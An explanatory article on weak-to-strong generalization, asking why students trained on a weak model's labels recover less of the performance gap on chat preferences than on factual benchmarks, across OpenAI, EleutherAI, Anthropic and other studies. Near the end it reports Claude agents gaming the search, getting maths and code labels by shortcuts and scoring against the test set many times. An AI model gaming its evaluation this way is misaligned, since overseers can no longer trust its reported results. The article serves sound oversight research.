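# Why preference judgments may generalize less well than factual tasks from imperfect supervision

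## How a strong model is trained by a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable language model trained on a less capable model's labels to become more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They saw it readily on benchmark questions with fixed answers, but much less when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They left the reason for the difference as an open question. The difference matters because developers shape chatbots partly through human judgments of which reply is better, and those judgments become less reliable as replies become harder for people to check. If models recover well from poor supervision about facts but badly from poor supervision about preferences, the good benchmark results are little reason to expect training on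 unreliable human feedback to work well.

### A true-or-false item and a preference pair

Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) built the SciQ dataset, described in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, by paying crowd workers to write exam questions from textbook passages. One question is what type of organism people commonly use to make foods such as cheese and yogurt. The right answer is "mesophilic organisms", microbes that grow best at moderate temperatures, and the wrong options are protozoa, gymnosperms and viruses. Burns and colleagues, who used SciQ as one of their benchmarks, split each question into true-or-false items that pair it with one proposed answer, so "mesophilic organisms" is labeled true and "viruses" false. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so random guessing scores 50%. The labels in this example are claims about microbiology that a reader can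 check in the textbook.

A preference pair consists of a request, two replies and a label recording which reply somebody chose. For an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from human judgments, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem has a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other plays on the old idea that goldfish have a three-second memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new. No textbook passage settles which poem to choose. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need only be better than the other, so both may be correct or both wrong. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, but developers usually discard the strength and keep only the winner, so a strong preference and a slight one get the same label.

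Every experiment of this type needs reference labels, which researchers treat as correct. The labels for the cheese question come from the answer key, but those for the goldfish example are somebody's judgment. A model that disagrees with that judgment may be making an error or may only be matching a different reader's taste.

### The three training runs

The researchers first create the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model, or training it further on one task, with the reference labels. For their language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept items that shared a question in the same half, so that the supervisor never labelled a question it had seen in training. Its labels are soft, meaning that where the answer key has "true", the supervisor gives a probability, say 0.8, that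 the proposed answer is right.

The researchers then fine-tune a larger pretrained model, called the strong student, on the second half of the data, using only the supervisor's labels. In a separate run, they fine-tune another copy of the same pretrained model on reference labels to measure how well it does the task with good supervision. This model, called the strong ceiling, is used only for comparison. They test the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the same held-out items and score them against the reference labels.

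Nothing in the student's training rewards it for beating its supervisor. Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, errors included, and with unlimited data a perfect fit would simply reproduce the supervisor. The hope is that pretraining has already given the larger model most of what the task requires, so that the weak labels only have to indicate which task it is. (How readily a pretrained model picks out the intended concept goes by the name of salience, and researchers measure it in several competing ways.)

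The usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of test items right, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 5/20 = 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

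The PGR is more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. One more point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR when the gap is 20 points, but 0.20 when it is 5. Preference tasks are more prone to this problem because even models trained with good supervision reach only modest accuracy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict their paid labellers' choices and reached 72.4% accuracy on the labellers who had supplied the training data. Guessing gives 50%, so if the ceiling were 72.4%, a supervisor and student that did better than guessing would both be within about 22 points of it.

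In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak supervisor stands in for human overseers, and the strong student stands in for a future model much more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. Small models may err in different ways from people, and a future model with long practice at predicting what humans write may copy human mistakes more easily than today's students copy a small model's. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues still used the same comparison and the same PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with two openly available Qwen models, one about eight times the size of the other. They tested chat preferences, checking mathematical answers and checking code, all as binary classification.

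### Scoring replies

On a true-or-false item the model gives one probability for one proposed answer. A preference pair calls for a comparison, and the standard tool is a reward model, which takes a request and a single reply and returns a number. Developers make one out of a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and fitting a layer with a single output in its place. The reward model scores the two replies separately, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability:

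P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Say the first goldfish poem scores 2 and the second scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73% chance that a judge will pick the first poem. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. During training, the penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the label favours the first poem and 1.31 if it favours the second. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

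In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is also a reward model. Burns and colleagues had it score both replies and used the resulting probability, 0.73 in the example, as the student's soft label. The student is right about a pair when it gives the higher score to the reply the human chose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a later study of weakly supervised reward models, uses the same setup of supervisor, student and ceiling.

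The formula assumes that each reply has one underlying strength and that judges' choices are noisy readings of it. If the two poems get equal scores, every reader might be indifferent between them, or half the readers might love the first poem and the other half hate it. A single score per reply does not distinguish these cases, even though in the second case every reader has a firm opinion and nobody has made a mistake.

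### Mistakes, wrong rules and differences of opinion

An annotator's label on the goldfish pair may differ from the reference label for several reasons, and the recorded label is the same in each case. The annotator may have preferred the poem that the reference label favors but clicked the wrong button. They may always pick the longer reply, a habit that Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data and that gives the right label only when the longer reply is better. Or they may have read both poems carefully and liked the joke about memory.

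Random label noise consists of errors that nothing in the input predicts. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines its simplest form, symmetric noise, as every label having the same fixed chance of being wrong, whatever the item. Systematic errors follow a pattern in the input, so a model can learn them. For example, two supervisors might each label 1,000 science items and get 800 right. The first makes its 200 errors at random, while the second accepts any answer that sounds like physics. One question in SciQ is about the phenomenon that makes global winds blow at a slant. The answer is the Coriolis effect, and the wrong options include "centrifugal effect" and "muon effect". The second supervisor would mark those wrong options correct too. Both supervisors are 80% accurate, but a student could learn to reproduce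 the second one's mistakes and not the first one's, because the first one's follow no pattern.

Real labeling errors are seldom purely random. They are more common on hard and ambiguous items, and they tend to run in particular directions. For example, Islam and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9 once specks fill its open top. Yet *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most algorithms for learning from bad labels dealt with errors that do not depend on the individual item. Burns and colleagues describe their weak supervisors' errors as item-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. In a middle case, the supervisor knows the easy answers and guesses at random on the hard ones, so a student could predict where the errors occur but not their direction.

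Annotator disagreement means only that different people gave the same item different labels. They may have made a mistake, read the item differently or wanted different things. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised a way to separate the mistakes from the other disagreements. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. A month or more later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by their reasons.

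According to the first sentence of one item, newspaper preprints cost perhaps as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece; according to the second, they cost as much as $5. Two annotators labeled the second sentence undetermined because the first gives only the low end of the price. Another labeled it false because the first mentions cents and not dollars, but later withdrew that reason. The study's rule therefore counts the "false" label as an error, but two of the other three annotators had accepted the reason, so a majority vote among them would have kept the label. The rule also misses errors by annotators who consistently apply a wrong criterion, because they will stand by their labels a month later.

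Most preference data can't be checked this way, because they record a choice without the reason for it. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The other 27% is some mixture of mistakes, habits and real differences of opinion, and we can't tell the proportions from the agreement rate alone.

### From factual to subjective tasks

"Factual" and "preference" are two ends of a range. The 22 language benchmarks in the 2023 experiments include the sentiment of film reviews and tweets, four sets of ethical judgments and a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English. These have answer keys, but the keys rest on human judgment, and readers can disagree about a sour joke on Twitter much as they do about a poem. Even SciQ, a set of science questions, has some questionable answers. For example, its answer key lists alpha decay as the least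 dangerous kind of radioactive decay. That is fair for a source outside the body, because skin stops the particles, but badly wrong for one that somebody has swallowed.

Many preference pairs depend on facts. The labellers for Ouyang and colleagues had to consider truthfulness, and about 15% of the requests in the comparison data were question-answering tasks. If one reply names the wrong president, choosing the other is a factual judgment expressed as a preference. Lambert notes that developers also build such pairs deliberately, with a correct solution to a mathematics problem as the chosen reply and an incorrect one as the rejected reply, and can train on them with the same Bradley–Terry formula. *RMGAP* (2026), by contrast, is a benchmark that controls for correctness and varies only the style of the replies. The best of the 24 reward models tested on it picked the preferred reply 70%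 of the time.

SciQ and the chat preference data differ not only in subject matter but also in format, the source of the reference labels, and how much people agree on those labels. Any of these differences could affect the performance gap recovered (PGR). The chat pairs in the 2023 experiments came from OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT's reward models, so outsiders can't count how many of the preferences depended on a fact.

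## The 2023 experiments: benchmark questions against chat preferences

In experiments published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues used a series of models that share the architecture and pretraining data of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. All were base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model in this series that is about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which is not itself in the series. The range of sizes let the researchers pair supervisors with students that were nearly their equals and with students that took millions of times as much computation to pretrain.

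### The three tasks

The language experiments used 22 public classification datasets. They cover science questions, reading comprehension, physical common sense, recognizing paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into two-way classification, as with the cheese question, and trained a separate supervisor, student and ceiling on each. Their main language results are medians over the 22 datasets.

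The chess puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. The model reads the moves of a game so far and writes the next one, which counts as correct only if it is the puzzle's best move. In one of the easier puzzles, Black has to give up the queen for a rook, because if White recaptures, Black's rook gives checkmate. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with the right moves, then gave its best guess for another 50,000, and the student trained on those guesses. All the models had already seen chess in pretraining, which included games between players rated 1800 or higher.

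For chat preferences, Burns and colleagues used private ChatGPT data, a mixture of several datasets. Each item contains a conversation ending with a user's message, several candidate replies, and human labelers' choices between pairs of those replies. The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons but did not use the model to train a chatbot, so their results measure how well it predicts preferences, not how a chatbot trained with it would behave.

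### Results of plain fine-tuning

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing on all three tasks, even without a method to help them ignore errors in the weak labels. The size of the gain varied widely.

On the language datasets, the median PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The increase with student size is encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise very capable models, because it means that stronger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap under the same supervisor.

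On chat preferences, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size, and larger students did not do noticeably better.

On the chat data, the plotted accuracies for all model sizes fall between roughly 60% and 72%. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 72%, a PGR of 10% would be a gain of only 1.2 points. Measurement noise alone is unlikely to explain the low PGR, because noise would raise it about as often as lower it, and the results for chat preferences were low across almost all pairings. A narrow gap does not force a low PGR either. In a separate experiment on recognizing objects in photographs, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the images, the student on 60.7% and the ceiling on 63.7%, so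 the student recovered 58% of a gap of about 7 points.

A more serious weakness is that the experiments compare a median over 22 language datasets with a single preference dataset. The language datasets differed a lot, and on some of them larger models did worse even with correct labels. Nobody can tell from one preference dataset whether preferences in general behave this way or whether OpenAI's dataset was unusually hard, as the worst few language datasets may also have been.

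### Chess, ethics and sentiment

The chess results suggest that having a right answer is not enough to make a task generalize well. A chess puzzle's best move is as definite as the answer to a science question, and software can check it. Yet with the smallest supervisors, the PGR on chess was close to zero, lower than the usual figure for chat preferences. With better supervisors, it could pass 40% when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. For any given supervisor, the PGR on chess fell as the student grew, whereas on the language datasets it tended to rise.

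Some of the chess students scored below a model of the same size without fine-tuning. They had learned chess from games in their pretraining data, and imitating a very weak player made them worse. PGR does not measure this loss because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student's performance before fine-tuning. Chess accuracies ranged from near zero to well above half for the best models, so a narrow performance gap does not explain the low PGR values.

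Chess therefore shows that an exact answer is not enough for good weak-to-strong generalization. It is weaker evidence on whether an exact answer helps, because choosing one move out of all the legal ones and writing it in chess notation differs from judging one proposed answer, and a supervisor that plays badly will be wrong on many more items than one that guesses between true and false. Chess looked much better than chat preferences when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but as bad or worse when it was large. Sorting tasks into factual and subjective does not explain why results rise with student size for language, fall for chess and stay roughly flat for preferences.

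The language datasets also blur the division between factual tasks and preferences, because some of their items are closer to a preference than to a question about the Coriolis effect. By a generous count, eight of the 22 datasets depend on human judgment: the seven on ethics, sentiment and acceptable English, and Social IQa, which covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. In one of the ethics datasets, the model reads a request and an excuse for not complying, then decides whether the excuse is valid.

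The published results do not show whether those eight had a lower PGR than the other 14. Burns and colleagues plotted every dataset separately, but for confidentiality they replaced the names with randomly ordered numbers, so the ethics plots cannot be identified. The median does not settle the question, because it could be above 50% even with no recovery at all on eight of the 22 datasets. For a side experiment on prompting, they named the seven datasets, four of which concern ethics or social situations, but reported only averages. Judgment-based benchmarks may therefore generalize as well as factual ones, which would count against subject matter as the explanation, or they may generalize less well without this showing in the median.

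### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Chess students did well with a supervisor slightly weaker than themselves and badly with a much weaker one, so Burns and colleagues tried a staged method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at every stage. Bootstrapping improved the PGR on chess, most of all for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with model size where it had previously leveled off.

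The same method gave only small improvements on the language datasets and none on chat preferences, although the researchers describe these trials as preliminary. They suggest that small steps help on chess because PGR is higher there for small steps than for large ones, whereas on preferences it is about the same for both.

That explanation is reasonable but does not quite account for a gain of zero. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, three successively larger models have ceilings of 64%, 68% and 72%, and each student recovers 10% of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling. Training the largest model directly would bring it to 61.2%. Going through the two intermediate models would give 60.4%, then about 61.2%, and finally 62.2%. The overall PGR would nearly double, from 10% to 19%, but a difference of one point of accuracy is easy to miss in a preliminary trial. Another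 possibility is that a student trained on weak labels makes a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests, perhaps because it passes on errors it learned from those labels. The published results do not distinguish between a small gain that was missed and a worse teacher, but either way bootstrapping did not help on the preference task as it did on chess.

### Differences in training and data

Burns and colleagues also trained the models differently across the three tasks. In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the training data, and the batch size is the number of items the model processes before each update to its weights. Early stopping means ending training at the point where the model does best on items set aside for this check, or going back to the version from that point.

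| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | 22 public datasets, each on its own | Public puzzles | Private mixture of datasets |
| The model's job | Classify one item | Write the next move | Score two replies separately |
| Weak label | Probability | Supervisor's top move | Probability |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |
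| Output layer starts from | Weights for "0" and "1" | Ordinary text output | Weights for an arbitrary token |

Early stopping is the only difference whose effect the researchers measured on both the language benchmarks and chat preferences. It favors the language benchmarks, because students tend to learn the supervisor's errors later in training, but the benefit was modest. Stopping based on weak labels added about 5 percentage points of PGR on the language datasets. On chat preferences, even stopping at the best possible moment, which requires the reference labels, added only about 5 points. Ideal stopping on both would have widened the gap, since the language students would have gained another 10 points.

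The difference in the number of epochs probably narrowed the gap between the language and chat results as well. A second pass gives the student another chance to memorize wrong labels, so any harm from it should fall on the language students. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a version of this point for a simplified network with plentiful data, showing that weak-to-strong generalization can appear early in training, while the student still fits the weak labels badly. On the chat data, students much larger than their supervisors began losing accuracy well before the end of their single epoch, and a second one would hardly have helped them. Students close in size to their supervisors were typically still gaining accuracy when training ended, so they may have been undertrained. Burns and colleagues did not report results for a second epoch.

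The number of epochs is a poor measure of how much training a student got, because the datasets differ in size. SciQ provided about 23,000 items, half of them for the student, so two epochs at a batch size of 32 come to about 700 weight updates. Five epochs of 50,000 chess puzzles come to about 7,800. Burns and colleagues did not give the number of chat comparisons, which matters because a student that sees more weak labels can imitate its supervisor more closely. If OpenAI's preference dataset was much larger than the usual benchmark, its size alone could have lowered the PGR. Training on random subsets of the comparisons would have been a simple way to check this, but they reported no such test.

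The effect of the batch size is unclear. With 220 items per batch, each adjustment averages over more labels, which should reduce the effect of random errors, but there are fewer adjustments per epoch, so a student may end up either less corrupted or less trained. Burns and colleagues did not vary the batch size on chat preferences. On some of the language datasets, they also tried freezing the pretrained model and fitting only a new output layer, with a batch size of 128 and up to 200 epochs. The pattern of generalization was similar. Fitting one layer is much simpler than adjusting a whole model, but the result suggests that good generalization on benchmarks does not depend on the combination of 32 items per batch and two epochs.

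The starting weights of the output layer may also have affected the results. Before fine-tuning, a language model's final layer has a set of weights for each token, a word or piece of a word that could come next. For the benchmarks, the researchers copied the weights for the tokens "0" and "1" into the new two-way output. The student's first guesses therefore reflected how well "1" would continue the text, and in much of a model's training text, 1 stands for "true". A reward model that starts from an arbitrary token's weights has no such link to the quality of a reply. A better starting point should help a student trained on poor labels more than a ceiling model trained on good ones, so this difference would raise the PGR on benchmarks. It is unlikely to explain much of a fivefold difference, but the researchers did not compare starting points.

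The task format seems a more likely explanation. A benchmark label applies to a single item, but a preference label only records which of two replies won. Any difference between the replies, such as length, tone or accuracy, could explain the choice, and the student has to infer which one the labels reflect. This could well lower the PGR, but it also makes the task harder for the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the net effect is uncertain. In a revised version of the paper published in 2024, Burns and colleagues added that base models may not naturally represent this kind of comparison.

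The 2023 experiments did not separate format from subject matter. The researchers could have done so by training a reward model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same science questions. A low PGR on these pairs would suggest that the format was responsible for the weaker generalization, while a high PGR would suggest that the preferences were. The chess task can't replace this test because it uses neither format. Anthropic's later experiments come closer because they put chat preferences, mathematics and code into the same binary form.

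The differences in the data mostly favor the benchmarks. The pretraining text probably included public benchmarks or questions much like them, and Burns and colleagues consider it very likely that it included simple science questions similar to those in SciQ. A student that has already seen the answers needs little from its supervisor, which would inflate the PGR. The paper's experiment with photographs was partly a check on this. The students in it had learned from images without any category labels, and they still recovered between 42% and 58% of the gap. High recovery is therefore possible without leaked answers, but the experiment does not measure how much leaked answers contributed to recovery on SciQ.

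The chat data, by contrast, came from several collections. If their labelers worked from different instructions, a student would have to learn several standards from one set of weak labels, whereas each benchmark has a single standard. That would probably lower the PGR. No experiment tested this explanation either, for example by training on each collection separately.

Several of these differences could each explain part of the contrast. The training procedure also matters. PGR on preferences rose from the original 10% to between 30% and 40% when the researchers first trained the student to reproduce the text of the chat replies, ignoring which ones people had preferred, and combined this with ideal early stopping. The subject matter therefore did not impose a fixed limit of 10%. However, Burns and colleagues wrote when they announced the results that the method that helped most on language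 tasks, which rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers, "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

Burns and colleagues did not settle what caused the contrast, and outsiders could not easily investigate it with the same materials. The preference data stayed private, and the released code reimplements the experiment for binary classification, with somewhat different settings from the original. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, soon reproduced the benchmark result, finding consistent weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets with openly available models, but testing the preference result required new preference data.

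## Repeating the comparison with open models on chat, mathematics and code

The benchmark half of the 2023 result is easy to repeat because the datasets are public and anyone can download suitable models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters. It tested 25 datasets, the 22 from Burns and colleagues and three others. On four of them, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. The PGR was above zero on all of the other 21.

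EleutherAI scored its models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true item a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. AUC depends only on how a model ranks items, so a student that ranks them well scores well even if it answers "true" too often. These PGR values are therefore not directly comparable in size with the accuracy-based ones from 2023.

Three of the four saturated datasets are sets of ethical judgments, on which even the half-billion-parameter supervisor had an AUC above 0.999. It seems more likely that something in the wording of the items gave away the answers than that the model had moral discernment. Excluding these three leaves five of the eight original benchmarks that depend on human judgment. All five are among the 21 with a positive PGR, so answers based on human judgment do not in themselves stop a student from beating its supervisor. However,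 EleutherAI did not train any reward models, so its experiments do not test the preference half of the contrast.

A positive PGR can also be very small, even on questions with fixed answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen-14B on labels from two weaker models, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. Besides SciQ they used CosmosQA, which asks what a short everyday narrative implies, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. These are their results for plain fine-tuning:

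| Benchmark | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |

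With GPT-2 as supervisor, the gap on BoolQ was 25 points and each question came with a passage to read, yet the student recovered less of the gap than students usually did on OpenAI's chat preferences. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which had helped so much on the 2023 benchmarks, made it perform worse than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues raised the PGR on BoolQ to 15% with GPT-2 and 41% with Qwen-1.8B by training the student on its own answers wherever a classifier predicted that it knew them. The spread among these three benchmarks is as large as the difference Burns and colleagues found between benchmarks and preferences.

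### Three tasks in one format

An Anthropic study from April 2026 comes closest to a side-by-side test. Wen and colleagues put chat preferences, mathematics and code into the same binary format and used the same two models for all three. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the chat version of EleutherAI's supervisor, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

For chat, the training pairs came from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For mathematics, the model judged whether a proposed answer to a competition-style problem was right, and for code, whether a program solved a programming problem. Each test set also had a part that differed from the training data. For chat, this part came from two reward-model benchmarks, for mathematics from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and for code from harder problems.

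Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The first trains the strong model on the weak labels, and the second uses only the labels the supervisor is confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, takes labels from the strong model itself. The fourth trains the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The researchers also tried simply prompting the strong model.

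Most of these baselines had a PGR of about 0.2, and the best one on chat reached 0.23. Anthropic describes a later result of 0.47 on code as double the human baseline, so the best tuned method on code would have scored about the same as the best one on chat.

The difference between preferences and factual tasks nearly disappeared. Recovery on preferences was somewhat higher than the 10% typical in 2023, and recovery on mathematics and code was far lower than on SciQ. Low recovery is evidently not unique to preferences. The result also fits the suspicion that format explained part of the original difference, since recovery was similar once the tasks shared a format. But Wen and colleagues changed the factual tasks as well as the format, so we cannot tell from their study which change mattered.

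They checked that a model could not solve the tasks by recalling its pretraining data. For code, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. If leaked answers raised scores on the 2023 benchmarks, factual tasks should do as badly as preference tasks without those leaks, and here they did.

This explanation is probably partly right, but it can't be complete. A student that learned about the Coriolis effect from textbooks can legitimately use that knowledge to answer a question about global winds, and a test that excludes recall excludes such knowledge along with leaked answers. Checking a competition answer also takes several steps of working, whereas recognizing a science fact takes hardly any. BoolQ also counts against this explanation, because it is as public as SciQ and its PGR was still low. The shifted parts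 of the test sets may also have lowered the PGR on all three tasks, because a student had to beat its supervisor on material unlike anything in its training, which the 2023 reward models did not have to do.

### What the Claude agents found

Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents searched for the method with the highest PGR on the chat task. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student was nearly as accurate as the ceiling model. Even heavily discounted, that figure would mean that preferences do not limit recovery to 10% or 20%.

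One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them. It uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden correct labels and re-estimating how the visible data depend on them. First, before any fine-tuning, the strong model compares the two replies in both orders under several differently worded prompts. For each comparison, the method records the margin, which is the log-probability of answering "A" minus that of answering "B". It uses these margins to set a starting probability that A is the better reply.

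The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of pairs, using the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary from prompt to prompt, and whether they favor the same reply as the weak label. Bayes' rule combines this reliability with the starting probability. Suppose the margins give a 70% chance that A is better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor picks the better reply only 60% of the time on such pairs, the chance that A is better drops to 61%, so the method still favors A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance drops to 21%, and the method favors B. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, and its predictions are used to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability. This cycle runs twice.

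This calculation uses no reference labels. The method infers reliability from the pattern of agreement between the two models, so it could not detect a preference for longer replies that both models shared.

A second method leaves the labels alone and discards half of the examples. It scored 0.75. The agents took embeddings from the strong base model, which are lists of numbers representing each example, such that examples the model treats as similar lie close together. They then scored each example on four things:

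- how well a simple classifier, fitted to other examples, predicts its weak label from the embedding
- how many of its nearest neighbors have the same weak label
- how densely populated its neighborhood is
- how close the supervisor's confidence comes to a middling level, about 89% for one of the two labels

The student trains only on the half with the highest combined score. This tends to remove labels that contradict those of similar examples, which are likely to be stray errors. The preference for middling confidence assumes that a very confident supervisor may have used a shortcut and a very unsure one is close to guessing.

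EleutherAI had tried a similar method on the benchmarks. It fitted the same two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and nearest neighbors, to the strong model's internal activations, and removed the 10% of examples whose weak labels disagreed most with the classifiers. The students did worse than with plain training. EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about those tasks. If so, selection had more room to help on chat, where plain training left most of the gap open. But the two results are only loosely comparable, because the Claude agents also removed five times as much data and could adjust their method based on the score.

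The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which affects every number they produced, because the best score from many attempts is partly due to luck. With 1,000 test items and a gap of 10 points, chance alone moves a PGR up or down by about 0.14. The top score among 100 equally good methods would then exceed their true PGR by roughly 0.35, or by less if the methods tend to fail on the same items. Some agents also tried many random seeds and built on the best one. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

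The other two tasks are a fairer check. The researchers allowed new settings for them but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's answers before fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. With the best method, chat and mathematics both came close to full recovery. Code came last, even though a computer can check its answers by running the program. This order has little to do with facts and preferences, and seems to depend more on how much the student could already do.

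The researchers kept mathematics and code, unlike chat, out of the search because the agents found ways to get the labels without using either the supervisor or the student's abilities. On mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. On code, the agents ran the programs, or worked out which language model had written each program and how often that model was right. Independent attempts at a problem with one right answer tend to agree on it, and a method can use that agreement to find the label, but it can't do this when comparing two poems about a goldfish. A high PGR on a factual task may therefore come partly from cues that preference data lack, although the baselines at 0.2 evidently gained little from them.

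The agents' success on chat did not carry over to a larger model. Wen and colleagues applied the label-correction method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. The untrained model's margins between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. For example, if the margins imply a 52% chance that A is better, Bayes' rule leaves the supervisor's choice in place unless the supervisor is barely more accurate than chance.

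The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit preferences the model did have, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and never let it reason first. That may be right, but they haven't tested it. The margins could also be weak because the model hasn't reliably learned which reply people would choose. In that case, the method failed for the same reason that preferences generalized poorly in 2023.

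### Judging the chatbot instead of the reward model

On open preference data, strong models are also often hardly better than weak ones at predicting the labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on human preferences. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% for the half-billion-parameter model to 65.7% for one fourteen times as large. If those two models were the supervisor and ceiling, one point of student accuracy would change the PGR by 0.31. In the comparisons by Lang and colleagues, even the better supervisor was about 10 points below the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports PGR values as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4% on public preference data. A student 1.23 points above its supervisor would score 1,537.5% if the ceiling were only 0.08 points above the supervisor.

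Researchers can also judge weak supervision by the chatbot it produces, instead of by how well the student predicts preferences. Tao and Li (2024) did this in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* and reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Burns and colleagues. Their supervisor was OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on part of a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful or harmless of two replies, and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models on these labels by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same models on the human labels for the same pairs.

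The chatbots trained on weak labels were as good as those trained on human labels, and often better. This held for students from several model families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and on a dataset of summaries. Tao and Li measured quality mainly by "gold reward", the score a large, separately trained reward model gives to the chatbot's replies. They also had GPT-4 compare replies to 100 requests, and neither kind of chatbot clearly won.

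Yet the weak labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li attribute this largely to poor human labels. In one example, a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits. One reply suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the other only asked whether the user meant benefits or nutrients. The human chose the second reply, but the weak model chose the first, which also had the higher gold reward. When the human and weak labels differed, the gold reward model scored the weak model's choice higher 44.3% of the time.

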